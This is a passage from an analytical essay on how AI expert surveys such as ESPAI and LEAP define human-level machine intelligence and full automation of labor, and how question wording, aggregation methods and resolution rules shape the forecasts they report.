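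One expert replied that they couldn't say what a typical human was, but Müller and Bostrom persuaded this person to answer anyway. The two organisers later noticed that "most human professions" could mean either most of the professions on a list or the professions in which most people work. A machine that could do only the most common jobs might fit the second meaning but not the first.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, based their definition on this one but made it more demanding. In ESPAI, HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, explained that the organisers changed it partly because they feared people had taken the old definition to mean a relatively low level of performance. This is essentially Sackman's worry that readers of the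 same sentence may each imagine a different machine.

The change made the definition stricter but also made the surveys harder to compare. In earlier surveys, the median date for an even chance of something like HLMI fell between 2035 and 2050. For the most similar ESPAI question, it was 2057. Grace found the later date surprising after several years of rapid progress, but less so given the new definition. Because the wording and opinions about AI had both changed, nobody could say how much each contributed to the later date.

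Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, introduced another version in their 2019 survey, "human-level machine intelligence", which has the same initials. It required machines to be collectively able to outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. This resolves both of Müller and Bostrom's difficulties by putting a number on "most" and replacing the typical human with the median paid worker. But the share of tasks machines can do depends on how work is divided into tasks, and there are many ways to divide it.

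Zhang and colleagues' results also raise a doubt about how closely respondents read definitions. New respondents gave their event an even chance by 2060, while the 2016 answers, recalculated by the same method, gave 2058 for ESPAI's stricter event. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that opinion was stable, but the less strict event should have had the earlier date. Either researchers had become more cautious between the surveys, or many of them had overlooked the details and dated something like "human-level AI" both times. When Zhang and colleagues put the 2016 wording again to 49 people who had answered it before, the group's date moved from 2062 to 2076. That fits the first explanation, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant.

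ESPAI's other headline event, FAOL, applies the same standard to occupations. The end of its definition states that, for any occupation, "machines could be built" to do the work. A strict reader might date FAOL before HLMI, since machines that could be built need not exist yet, but respondents placed it decades after HLMI.

| Event | Amount of work | Standard | Must machines be cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
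| Müller and Bostrom's HLMI | Most professions | At least as good as a typical human | No |
| ESPAI's HLMI | Every task | Better than human workers | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues' human-level machine intelligence | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median person paid to do the task | No |
| ESPAI's FAOL | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Yes |

### How two careful readers could date HLMI differently

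Almost every phrase in ESPAI's definition of HLMI can be read in more than one way, though the definition looks exact. In the 2023 questionnaire, Grace and colleagues added instructions to ignore any intrinsic advantage of being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

"Unaided" presumably rules out a person who corrects the machine's work, but whether it rules out a manager who assigns the work or a technician who repairs the robot is less clear. This makes no difference if a reader takes "every task" literally, because managing and repairing are tasks too, and machines must eventually do them. On a looser reading, it could change the date a reader gives for the event.

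If "every task" is taken literally, a single craft that machines can't do could delay HLMI for years after they can do everything else. But people often say "every" when they mean nearly every. The exception for jurors is also hard to apply. Some readers would extend it to priests and say that a congregation's preference for a human doesn't count. Others would say that human company is a large part of what a priest offers, so the exception would remove the task itself.

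"Better than human workers" could mean better than the average worker or better than the best one, and a machine might surpass the average surgeon long before it surpassed the best. Whether a machine works "more cheaply" depends on whose wages are used for comparison. A robot might fold clothes for less than a shop assistant earns in Zurich but for more than one earns in Dhaka. Wages could also fall once machines compete for the work, and machines would then have to become cheaper still.

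The instruction to consider feasibility is sensible, because laws and habits could delay the use of a machine that already works, but it makes the event harder to observe. For ESPAI's narrower tasks, Grace and colleagues call a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year, even if it chose not to. If respondents apply this definition to HLMI, then HLMI can arrive without anybody building the machines. The word "every" adds another difficulty, because a laboratory might be able to automate any one task within a year but not all of them in that time.

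Suppose that by 2045 software does all office work better than anyone, and robots in demonstrations do every manual job better than the average worker. The best surgeons still outperform the robots, and in poor countries human labour is still cheaper. A lenient reader, who compares machines with average workers at rich-country wages, would say that HLMI has arrived. A strict reader might wait until 2060, when robots outperform the best surgeons and cost less than the lowest-paid workers. If both readers had correctly predicted these developments in 2023, their survey answers would still have been 15 years apart.

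The ambiguity will matter little if machines go from average to unbeatable within a year or two and costs fall just as fast, because lenient and strict readings of the definition will then give nearly the same date. If robots lag far behind software, the two dates will be far apart. ESPAI's combined forecast in 2023 gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Compared with that 20-year spread, a difference of a year or two between readings would hardly be noticeable, but one of 15 years would be.

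### Laundry, Go and thinking aloud

ESPAI's 39 narrow tasks are much closer to the engineering forecasts that Sackman preferred. A robot must fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". In the computer game StarCraft 2, a system must beat the best players at least half the time while seeing only a video of the screen. In the board game Go, it must defeat the best players after training on no more games than those players have played. As a baseline for the Go task, respondents also read that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life.

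Other tasks are defined more loosely. A telephone banking system must not annoy customers more than human staff do, and a machine's explanation of its moves in a game must feel concise and complete to a layman. An organiser could test either on a group of customers or laymen, but would first have to decide how many people to ask and how to measure annoyance. Another task is to compose a song good enough to reach the US Top 40. Reaching the Top 40 would show that the task had been done, but a song that failed to chart might also have been good enough.

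Because the tasks need only be feasible, a successful demonstration shows that a task was possible by that date, but it may have been possible earlier. A task that nobody has demonstrated may also be feasible, since the laboratories may not have tried it. Anyone who wants to mark a forecast as too early has to judge what the laboratories could have done by the forecast date.

Detail can also get lost between the questionnaire and the published chart. Respondents read full descriptions, but the chart has room only for labels as short as Delphi items. Grace warned in 2017 that readers might conclude from the chart that AI research was harder to automate than mathematical research. The AI item covered the whole occupation of AI researcher, while the mathematical item covered a narrow task.

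Even perfectly clear narrow tasks don't together make up HLMI. Sackman suggested that an item this complex might warrant a whole questionnaire, and ESPAI partly does this. AI Impacts explains that the 2016 survey asked about human-level AI directly, through a series of occupations, and through how far respondents' own subfields had come. The organisers hoped this would reduce the noise from unknown framing effects. Asking in several ways can reveal that people are imagining different things, but it doesn't establish which of those things the survey is about.

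Organisers can also find out how people interpret a question before the survey starts. Sackman quoted Thompson, who had tried Delphi on drug abuse and concluded in 1973 that organisers needed to do substantial pre-testing. Experts in that field disagreed about basic assumptions and had no agreed vocabulary. ESPAI's organisers developed their 2016 questions through interviews with machine-learning researchers, and later tested new questions on AI researchers and students. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes these tests, in which people took the survey while saying aloud what they thought the questions meant and how they were working out their answers.

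This is a good remedy for the inkblot problem, because the organiser can hear which event a person has in mind and reword the question. It evidently didn't remove every difficulty, since the unexplained gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates has appeared in every round. Rewording questions also makes it harder to compare answers across years. ESPAI's organisers therefore keep nearly all the wording the same, which preserves faults as well. In one version of the HLMI question, for example, respondents give a probability for 40 years ahead, while the other questions use 50. An earlier survey introduced the difference by mistake, and Grace and colleagues kept it for consistency.

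Pre-testing can show that people understand a question today, but not that they will agree decades later on whether the event has happened. For that, an organiser needs a resolution rule, which states how to decide the outcome.

### LEAP's three scenarios

LEAP's organisers, at the Forecasting Research Institute, tried both a long description and a rule for deciding the outcome. In the first wave, in 2025, panelists read a three-and-a-half-page question describing slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI reviews research literature as well as a capable PhD student and can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Robots in some homes can load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and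 develops new cures for cancer.

The organisers also specified some details that ESPAI leaves open. A capability counted only if its computing cost was no higher than an appropriate human professional's 2025 salary for the same working time. Fixing the year keeps the cost limit from changing if wages later fall.

This is roughly the kind of detailed scenario that Sackman wanted in place of one-sentence items, but readers still disagreed about what it described. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected in a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, that even the slow scenario was AGI or nearly so, and that panelists had no less ambitious option. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought the opposite, that the slow scenario had already been achieved. Murphy and colleagues themselves summarised the slow scenario as a plateau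 close to current levels.

Longer descriptions can make it easier or harder to tell whether an event has happened. Each scenario bundles many capabilities, and the world may match one scenario on novels and another on dishwashers. Readers then have to decide how much weight each capability deserves. The organisers recognised this and asked panelists to pick the scenario that fitted best overall.

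The worst confusion was over what panelists were forecasting. LEAP asked them what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, not how likely each scenario was. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. When the report came out on 10 November 2025, Murphy and colleagues presented these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves.

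Bouchard pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure the candidate will win. In *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, another forum writer, titotal, calculated how far the two could differ.

In a slightly adapted version of titotal's example, a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. She should therefore expect an average share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. This is her best answer if the organisers penalise the square of the error, as titotal reports that LEAP does. If they penalised the absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. Under LEAP's rule, her answer would match her 23% probability if she expected the panel to be unanimous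 and always right.

Probably few panelists did this calculation. titotal noted that the researchers themselves had described the question in different ways, and thought respondents had probably confused the versions too. One respondent, a superforecaster, admitted that he had. The 23% is therefore still hard to interpret. The original description of the result was correct for panelists who misread the question and gave a plain probability but wrong for those who read it properly, and nobody knows how many panelists were in each group.

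By 2 December, the Forecasting Research Institute had changed the text to report that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say the world most closely matched the rapid scenario. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated the corrected wording on his blog for both the rapid and slow scenarios. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, said the mistake had no large effect on the results because several pieces of evidence supported each of the five main findings. titotal accepted that the rest of the report could stand, but pointed out that only a handful of the 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general, and that the scenario question was probably the one most readers cared about.

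### Opinion as the judge of opinion

Sackman had already objected to Joseph Martino's proposal to settle forecasts by going back to the experts later and asking them whether the events had happened. Sackman called this "opinion validated by opinion". He thought it would measure only the consistency of Delphi results over time, which is a kind of reliability, and would not test their validity.

The objection partly applies to LEAP. Some of the 2025 forecasters may also vote in 2030, and those who predicted rapid progress will have a reason to vote that it happened. People may also get used to new machines and expect more before they call progress rapid.

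But Sackman went too far in treating the later poll as a repeat of the first. People asked in 2030 whether something has happened will have seen five more years of evidence than people asked in 2025 whether it will. A jury's verdict is also an opinion, but people use it to judge an accusation because the jurors have heard the evidence and had no part in making the charge. LEAP's voters will have seen the evidence, but they won't be independent of the forecasts. The organisers could fix this by recruiting judges who had made no forecasts.

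The Forecasting Research Institute's main argument for a vote is that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Without a way to settle this, nobody could score the forecasts or find out which groups had forecast well. Karger also gave the example of Bob, a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob what his peers will say separates his view from theirs, and a researcher can reward him for predicting their answers correctly.

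titotal replied that a single answer can't separate the two. Someone who expects half the panel to vote "rapid" may be unsure about AI and trust the panel completely, or may think that panelists vote at random. titotal suggested first asking for the probability of each scenario, then for the chance that it would be the panel's most common choice. Nobody can score the first answer objectively, but it reveals what the expert believes. The second can be scored against the vote.

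LEAP's 2026 question, on whether most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, is close to titotal's second question. Because the question sets a threshold of "most" for the share of votes, the event either happens or doesn't, and the answer is a probability. That probability still combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel.

Voting also shows how clear the scenarios were, an advantage Sackman didn't consider. If 95% of voters choose the same scenario, they have probably understood it in much the same way. If they split three ways after seeing the same five years of progress, the scenarios were too ambiguous and the forecasts deserve little weight. ESPAI provides no such check for HLMI, because Grace and colleagues specify neither a test nor a judge. If researchers disagree in 2047 about whether it has arrived, they will have only the definition to go by.

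Objective measures avoid these problems, but they usually cover less. Anyone with the right statistics can check AI's share of US electricity use, which LEAP also asks about, but that figure is weak evidence of whether AI can do original research. A co-author of the report defended LEAP as a portfolio in which most questions are easy to resolve and a few cover broader developments. This seems reasonable as long as readers can tell which kind of question a given number comes from.

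The Forecasting Research Institute has continued to use the broad scenarios. In the eighth wave, it asked when the rapid scenario would arrive. In the ninth, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), forecasters considered specific progress scenarios when estimating many of the risks, so that the institute could partly isolate the additional risk from rapid progress. If forecasters still disagree about what a scenario describes, some of the differences between their risk estimates will come from that disagreement.

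## How far does the wording of a question change the forecast?

### A party of 35,000 members

McGregor's 1938 experiment on predicting the US Communist Party's membership is Sackman's clearest evidence that a questionnaire can change a forecast. One group of 246 people answered twice, first without any figures and later with inflated ones. Another 376 people saw the true figures.

| Figures supplied | People | Middle half of the predictions | Average prediction |
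|---|---|---|---|
| None | 246 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | Too scattered to average |
| True | 376 | 33,000 to 38,000 | 35,100 |
| Five times too large | 246 | 160,000 to 180,000 | 172,000 |

Without figures, the guesses formed separate clusters below 25,000, around 100,000, around 500,000 and between one and five million. With the true figures, the average prediction exactly matched the party's 1935 membership, and with the false ones it came close to the inflated 1935 figure of 175,500. Most people evidently took the latest number and assumed little would change.

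The false figures produced about as much agreement as the true ones. The middle half of the answers spanned about 12% of the average in the group shown false figures and 14% in the group shown true ones. An organiser who looked only at the spread could not have told which group was badly wrong.

So people facing an unfamiliar question rely heavily on any number that comes with it. AI researchers know far more about AI than most of McGregor's subjects could have known about the Communist Party, but they have no past dates for HLMI from which to extrapolate.

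However, McGregor changed what people knew, so his result isn't strictly a framing effect. To measure one, an organiser has to give everyone the same facts and vary only the way of asking.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

ESPAI's organisers randomly assign respondents to different question wordings. In 2023, half the respondents received fixed-probabilities questions and gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The other half received fixed-years questions and gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person received the same type of question throughout the survey.

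Someone with a settled opinion would give equivalent forecasts on either form. A person who thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years should write "20 years" on the first and "50%" on the second. Because people received one form or the other at random, the two groups (875 and 837 people) should have held similar opinions, and a large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

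The wording made a large difference. Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years for the fixed-probabilities group and 34 years for the fixed-years group. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives the 2022 survey's figures as 29 and 46 years.

The raw answers show the same thing without any curve fitting. Grace published the median answers to each version of the question for 2016, and Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) gives them for 2023. Respondents asked about full automation of labor (FAOL) also received one of the two forms.

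| What respondents had to supply | Median answer, 2016 | Median answer, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 40 years | 20 years |
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 30% | 50% |
| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 90 years | 70 years |
| Chance of FAOL within 20 years | 0.01% | 2% |
| Chance of FAOL within 50 years | 3% | 10% |

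In 2023, the typical respondent who was asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving named a year 20 years away. When the question instead asked for probabilities at given years, the typical respondent gave 30% at 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40 years.

The effect also appears with ordinary jobs, so it isn't due only to the strangeness of HLMI. Among respondents who named a year by which machines would have an even chance of being able to replace retail salespeople, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. Among those who instead gave a probability for 2043, the median was only 50%. Grace had also seen the effect outside AI research, when she tested most of the questions on workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk.

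Nobody has established why the two forms of the question produce different forecasts. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace and colleagues note that forecasting researchers had documented such differences before, but had no clear guidance on which form gives more accurate predictions. One possible reason for the difference is that a fixed-probabilities question presupposes that HLMI will some day be 90% likely. A respondent who doubts this can write "never", but is prompted for a number of years. On the fixed-years form, the same person can write a low probability in every box.

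The wording of the question has less effect on comparisons between surveys. From 2022 to 2023, the forecast shortened by 12 years in both groups, from 29 years to 17 in one and from 46 to 34 in the other. The organisers kept the same wording and the same equal split, so neither can explain the shift. The date itself is still in doubt, because the difference in wording separated the two groups' forecasts by 17 years in each survey, more than the much-reported 12-year shift.

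### Why does full automation come 69 years later?

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates is larger still. It was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023, when the dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. Respondents again received one question or the other at random, so the gap cannot be due to more pessimists being asked about FAOL.

Full automation of labor should, if anything, come before high-level machine intelligence. An occupation is a complex task, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. In the forum post *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a former AI Impacts employee considers possible explanations for why respondents put full automation later, and finds none completely satisfactory. Some of these explanations can be weighed more exactly using the survey data.

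One possible explanation for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is a difference in the instructions. Only the HLMI respondents read that they should assume science continues "without major negative disruption", so FAOL respondents might have allowed for wars and other catastrophes. The former employee doubts that many people read so closely, and the explanation also requires researchers to think catastrophe implausibly likely. In 2023 the median fixed-years respondent gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years if there was no disruption, and the median for FAOL was 2% with no such condition. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, both figures can be right only if the chance of avoiding disruption is at most 2/30, or about 7%. AI researchers would have to be at least 93% sure of a catastrophe for science within two decades. The 2016 medians of 10% and 0.01% would make them at least 99.9%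 sure. These medians come from different people, so the calculations are rough, but no plausible correction would make the explanation credible.

Respondents may also have dated the adoption of machines rather than their feasibility, because "full automation of labor" sounds like something that happens to the workforce. In an early version of their 2023 paper, Grace and colleagues wrote that their question testing had made this seem possible. But both groups of respondents read an instruction to think about feasibility. For this explanation to hold, those who ignored it would also have to expect employers to keep hiring people for more than fifty years to do jobs that machines could do better and more cheaply.

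The questions that came before FAOL are a more promising explanation for its later dates. Respondents first dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named and dated an occupation they thought likely to be among the last automated. To be consistent, they could not give FAOL an earlier date than that occupation. Respondents asked about HLMI did not have to search for the hardest task. If the search made people notice obstacles they would otherwise have overlooked, FAOL may be the better considered forecast.

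But the answers were already late before respondents reached the question about all occupations. In 2023, they expected surgeons and AI researchers to be automated later than HLMI would arrive, even though HLMI is supposed to include everything those people do. The earlier questions may have added to the gap, but they can't have created all of it.

The former employee also suggests that HLMI respondents had just forecast dates for a few narrow tasks, most of them fairly easy, and took these as typical of "every task". This can't explain the 2016 gap, because that year the organisers asked their questions in roughly the order Grace and colleagues list them, with HLMI at the beginning and the narrow tasks near the end.

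The remaining explanation is that respondents understood the words differently. The answers give little support to the idea that they thought of tasks as mental and occupations as partly physical, and expected robots to lag behind. When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the largest group, 91, chose one in computing or mathematics, and another 77 chose a science. They also expected AI researchers to be automated later than surgeons, whose work is much more manual.

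More likely, many respondents understood a task as something short and well specified. One of the narrow tasks was to take a one-sentence research question in machine learning, run a study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Respondents expected this before HLMI, but they expected machines to replace AI researchers well after it. A researcher also has to decide which questions are worth asking, supervise students and notice when a project is failing, and respondents might not have counted these as tasks. If so, the two questions concern different events, and the gap comes from the ambiguity of "every task" and not from framing alone. Even so, it would be odd to expect machines that could do every well-specified piece of work better than people to need another seven decades to learn the rest, so the gap probably has several causes.

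A third estimate in ESPAI might help decide between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. At that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This is weak support for the earlier date, because the areas don't cover all human work, and Grace and colleagues point out that no particular share of them has to reach human level before AI does so in general.

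A direct test would be to put both questions to the same people and ask those who gave very different dates whether they had two different events in mind or had contradicted themselves. AI Impacts (2022) took a step in this direction by following the FAOL question with an optional box for comments on how the respondent had interpreted it.

### From three numbers to one date

The 2023 survey's date of 2047 comes from the average of the gamma curves that the organisers fit to the respondents' answers, so no respondent had to give that date. Each curve starts at zero and climbs towards 100%. One number sets its shape and another sets how far it stretches in time. The computer chooses the two numbers that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the person's three probabilities.

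For example, a respondent who gave the 2023 median answers for HLMI would put the chance at 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of about 17 years closely fits these answers, giving 10%, 50% and 88%.

Other answers fit badly, since a curve with two adjustable numbers can't always pass through three points. Adamczewski found that one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to that person's answers gave 99.98%. He judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. But when he used curves that passed exactly through all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed.

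The choice of curve matters more for dates beyond the years respondents considered. Fixed-years respondents gave no probabilities for FAOL beyond 50 years. Their median at 50 years was only 10%, so for most of them the shape of the curve determines how the probability rises after that. The 2116 date is 93 years away, so it is largely an extrapolation. Every gamma curve also approaches 100%, so the method can't represent someone who thinks there is a fair chance that full automation will never be possible.

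The average of all the curves may not resemble any respondent's opinion. Adamczewski found that one large cluster of respondents put the probability of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2100 near zero and another put it near 100%, so the average fell in between.

The organisers pool the answers to the two forms of the question in the same way. In the following example, one group gives HLMI an even chance of arriving within 17 years and another group of equal size gives it an even chance within 34 years, as in the 2023 survey. The other percentages are invented.

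| Years from now | Fixed-probabilities group | Fixed-years group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 16% | 25% |
| 17 | 50% | 28% | 39% |
| 24 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 34 | 70% | 50% | 60% |

The pooled date is 24 years, which neither group gave, and it depends on how many people received each form. If the organisers had given fixed-years questions to three-quarters of the respondents, the pooled chance at 24 years would be 45%, and it would reach 50% only after about 29 years. Grace and colleagues split the forms equally because they had no reason to trust one more than the other. That is fair, but it means that an administrative decision can move the forecast by five years without anyone changing their opinion about AI.

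### A narrow interval around an uncertain date

Sackman complained that Delphi reports usually left out standard errors, which gave the results an "aura of precision". ESPAI's organisers, by contrast, publish a 95% confidence interval around the combined curve, calculated by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample from the actual respondents by computer, allowing repeats, recalculate the combined forecast, and do this thousands of times. The interval contains the middle 95% of the results.

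The interval shows how far the forecast might have moved if a different set of similar researchers had happened to answer the same mixture of questions. It doesn't show the effect of the wording, because all the simulated surveys contain the same wordings. A larger sample reduces the error that comes from who happened to answer, but not an error that all the respondents share. In the example above, making each group a hundred times larger would make the interval about ten times narrower, but it would still sit around 24 years, even though the two groups said 17 and 34.

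The interval doesn't measure disagreement either. Grace and colleagues warn that it narrowed from 2022 to 2023 because more people took part, not because their views had converged. Adamczewski calculated that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. When he combined the HLMI and FAOL answers, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. A casual reader could easily take a thin band around a curve to mean that researchers nearly agree. The statistics Sackman asked for can therefore add to the aura of precision if readers don't know which kind of error they measure.

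### Five per cent, or one in 15 million

The form in which people write a probability can change a forecast far more than the choice between asking for years and asking for probabilities, at least when the probability may be tiny. In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues reported an experiment in which college graduates estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. According to Bouchard, the median was 5% when people answered in percentages. Others answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of some rare events, and their median was 1 in 15 million, which is smaller by a factor of 750,000.

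The groups differed in both the format and the examples they were given, so the result doesn't show which mattered. One example put the chance of being killed by lightning at 1 in 300,000, and the second group's median for extinction was fifty times lower. Like McGregor's subjects, they may have used the number they were shown as a reference point. But people who answer in percentages also get a hint, because a scale from 0 to 100 makes 1% look like the smallest sensible answer above zero.

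The experiment casts doubt on one of ESPAI's best-known results, the median of 5% for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power because of AI. Grace responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that someone whose real guess was 0.0001%, but who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. Many respondents wrote 10% or more, and it would be strange if those answers also stood for tiny numbers. She adds that, to her knowledge, the effect has been seen only once, and that nobody has shown the 1-in-X answers to be more reliable. People who have thought hard about the subject have also presumably come across other rare risks, yet their estimates are similar to other people's or somewhat higher.

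The first two points are good arguments against the idea that people round a tiny number up. They are less convincing if people had no number in mind and used 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". In that case the lightning example would not have corrected a misreported belief, because there was no definite belief to report. The last point is weaker, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to think about it, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. Her caution about a single experiment is reasonable, especially as its subjects were members of the public, whereas AI researchers work with probabilities professionally.

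In 2023, ESPAI's organisers put three differently worded questions about extinction to random groups, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. This is good evidence that the differences between those wordings mattered little. But all three questions asked for an ordinary probability, and none used odds or examples of rare events, so their agreement is not evidence for or against the effect that Karger and colleagues found.

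One of LEAP's authors replied to Bouchard that the experiment shows a special difficulty in measuring low probabilities and shouldn't be taken to represent framing in general. This seems right for the headline dates, which rest on probabilities of 10% and above or on horizons of decades. But the same difficulty applies to the most extreme FAOL answers, such as the 2016 median of 0.01% within 20 years, because people seem least able to say what they mean at such low probabilities.

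### Does it help to publish several wordings?

When Gordon and Helmer reworded items between rounds in 1964, they could only guess how much of the change in dates came from the new words. ESPAI's organisers can measure this because they give different wordings to random groups at the same time. In 2023, for example, half the people who answered a question about the priority of AI safety research saw an extra example, about bias in AI systems, and it made no significant difference to their answers. With only one version of each question, the organisers couldn't have known that wording mattered for the HLMI question but made no significant difference here.

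Grace and colleagues themselves write that if seemingly unimportant changes in wording lead to large changes in the answers, even the combined answer to any particular question is not an accurate guide. Using several wordings helps in one respect, because a date based on two of them depends less on the quirks of either.

But averaging cancels errors only when they point in different directions. If one form of the question makes forecasts too early and the other makes them too late, the truth may lie between 17 and 34 years. If both forms push forecasts in the same direction, the average will also be wrong, and the survey doesn't show which is the case. A third form of the question could shift the average again.

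Publishing the separate results also helps only if readers look at them. Adamczewski examined 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, and six of these gave only HLMI. The seventh also gave the later date, for FAOL. Even Grace left FAOL out of a summary of the 2022 results, which Stein-Perlman (2022) shared on a forum in *2022 AI expert survey results*. She gave 37 years for HLMI and remarked that this figure "biasedly" omitted the FAOL answers.

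Adamczewski accepts that most people will remember one result, so he proposes a fairer one. He gives HLMI and FAOL equal weight, takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean, and gets a 50% chance by 2073. He would prefer people to quote a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. The range is an improvement because nobody can mistake it for a date on which experts agree. The 2073 figure has the same weakness as the pooled date in the example, since it falls 26 years after one forecast and 43 years before the other. If respondents took "task" and "occupation" to mean different things, the figure is not a forecast of any event.

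In a footnote he allows that a purist might call expert opinion on the matter "undefined or unstable". That is too strong for HLMI, since both forms of the question gave an even chance within a few decades, and either answer would be useful to a government deciding whether to prepare. The description is close to accurate for FAOL, where the answers split into two groups and the forecast date has shifted by decades between surveys that used the same definition.

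To correct for the effect of wording, organisers would need a reason to prefer one wording to another. They could use a second round to show respondents their own inconsistent answers and ask which they would keep, without showing them the group's opinion. They could also compare each wording's forecasts for the narrow tasks with what happened, since respondents gave dates for these tasks under both wordings and many of the dates were less than ten years away.

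## Who counts as an expert, and do experts forecast better than others?

Sackman charged that Delphi's organisers had never established what made their panelists experts, and that experts forecast no better than other informed people. Either charge can be true without the other, since a panel may forecast well even if nobody has documented its members' expertise, and members with documented expertise may forecast no better than students.

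### What made a Delphi panelist an expert?

The 1966 testing standards asked publishers who relied on experts to describe those experts' professional experience and qualifications. Sackman found no Delphi study that did this for each panelist. Some organisers listed names and a few added employers, but he never saw an organiser show that a panelist's training and experience met an objective test of expertise. Without this information, another organiser couldn't assemble a comparable panel, and a reader couldn't tell whether the panelists were leading specialists or the organiser's acquaintances.

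He also doubted that the right experts existed. Many Delphi items required knowledge of a new technology and also of economics, public policy, psychology, law and medicine, which was more than any one person could have. He compared panelists to the blind men in the fable, each of whom describes only the part of the elephant he has touched.

A panel can include people with all the necessary knowledge, but taking their median answer doesn't combine it. Suppose an engineer expects home computer terminals to work by 1980, and an economist expects households to be able to afford them by 1995. Widespread use has to wait for both, so someone who understood both subjects would say 1995 at the earliest. If each panelist answers from their own field, their median answer is about 1987.

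Sackman described an "expert halo effect", in which a Delphi study's director, panelists and client all trust its forecast too much because experts made it.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would happen next. This raised the question of what "expert" meant. Forecasts that contradict each other can't all be right, so credentials alone can't make someone a good forecaster. One alternative is to define expertise by past accuracy, as researchers do when they select superforecasters. Delphi's organisers could hardly have done this in 1974, because almost nobody had tracked how accurate forecasters were.

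### What the early comparisons measured

Sackman argued that if any informed group gives much the same answers as experts, then a Delphi study reports informed opinion and its claim to expertise is unfounded. He collected the available comparisons of experts with other groups and added one from his own teaching.

| Study | Groups | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGregor and Cantril, separately (1938) | Students and teachers, laypeople and professionals, over 600 in all | Predictions of social events | No significant difference |
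| Kaplan, Skogstad and Girshick (1950) | 26 people, split by their scores on a knowledge test | Accuracy of short-term forecasts | 56% for the better-informed half, 50% for the rest |
| Campbell (1966) | Two seminar groups, one with more experience of economic forecasting | Accuracy on 16 economic indicators | Experienced group closer 20 times, the other 10 times, two ties |
| Dalkey (1969) | People who rated themselves more knowledgeable, and the whole group | Accuracy on almanac questions | No advantage for the self-rated experts |
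| Reisman and colleagues (1969) | Laypeople and experts | Ratings of 250 social service packages | High correlation |
| Bedford (1972) | 25 housewives and 26 experts | Forecasts about communication services in the home | "Remarkably few differences" |
| Sackman's classes | About a dozen graduate students at a time, and Gordon and Helmer's panels | Expected order of future events | Median rank correlation of about 0.70 |

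Only Kaplan's and Campbell's studies compared the forecasting accuracy of groups that differed in knowledge or experience, and the more expert group did better in both. Most of the other studies compared one group's opinions with another's. Two groups that gave exactly the same dates would be equally accurate, but a high correlation or the lack of a significant difference is a much weaker result than identical dates.

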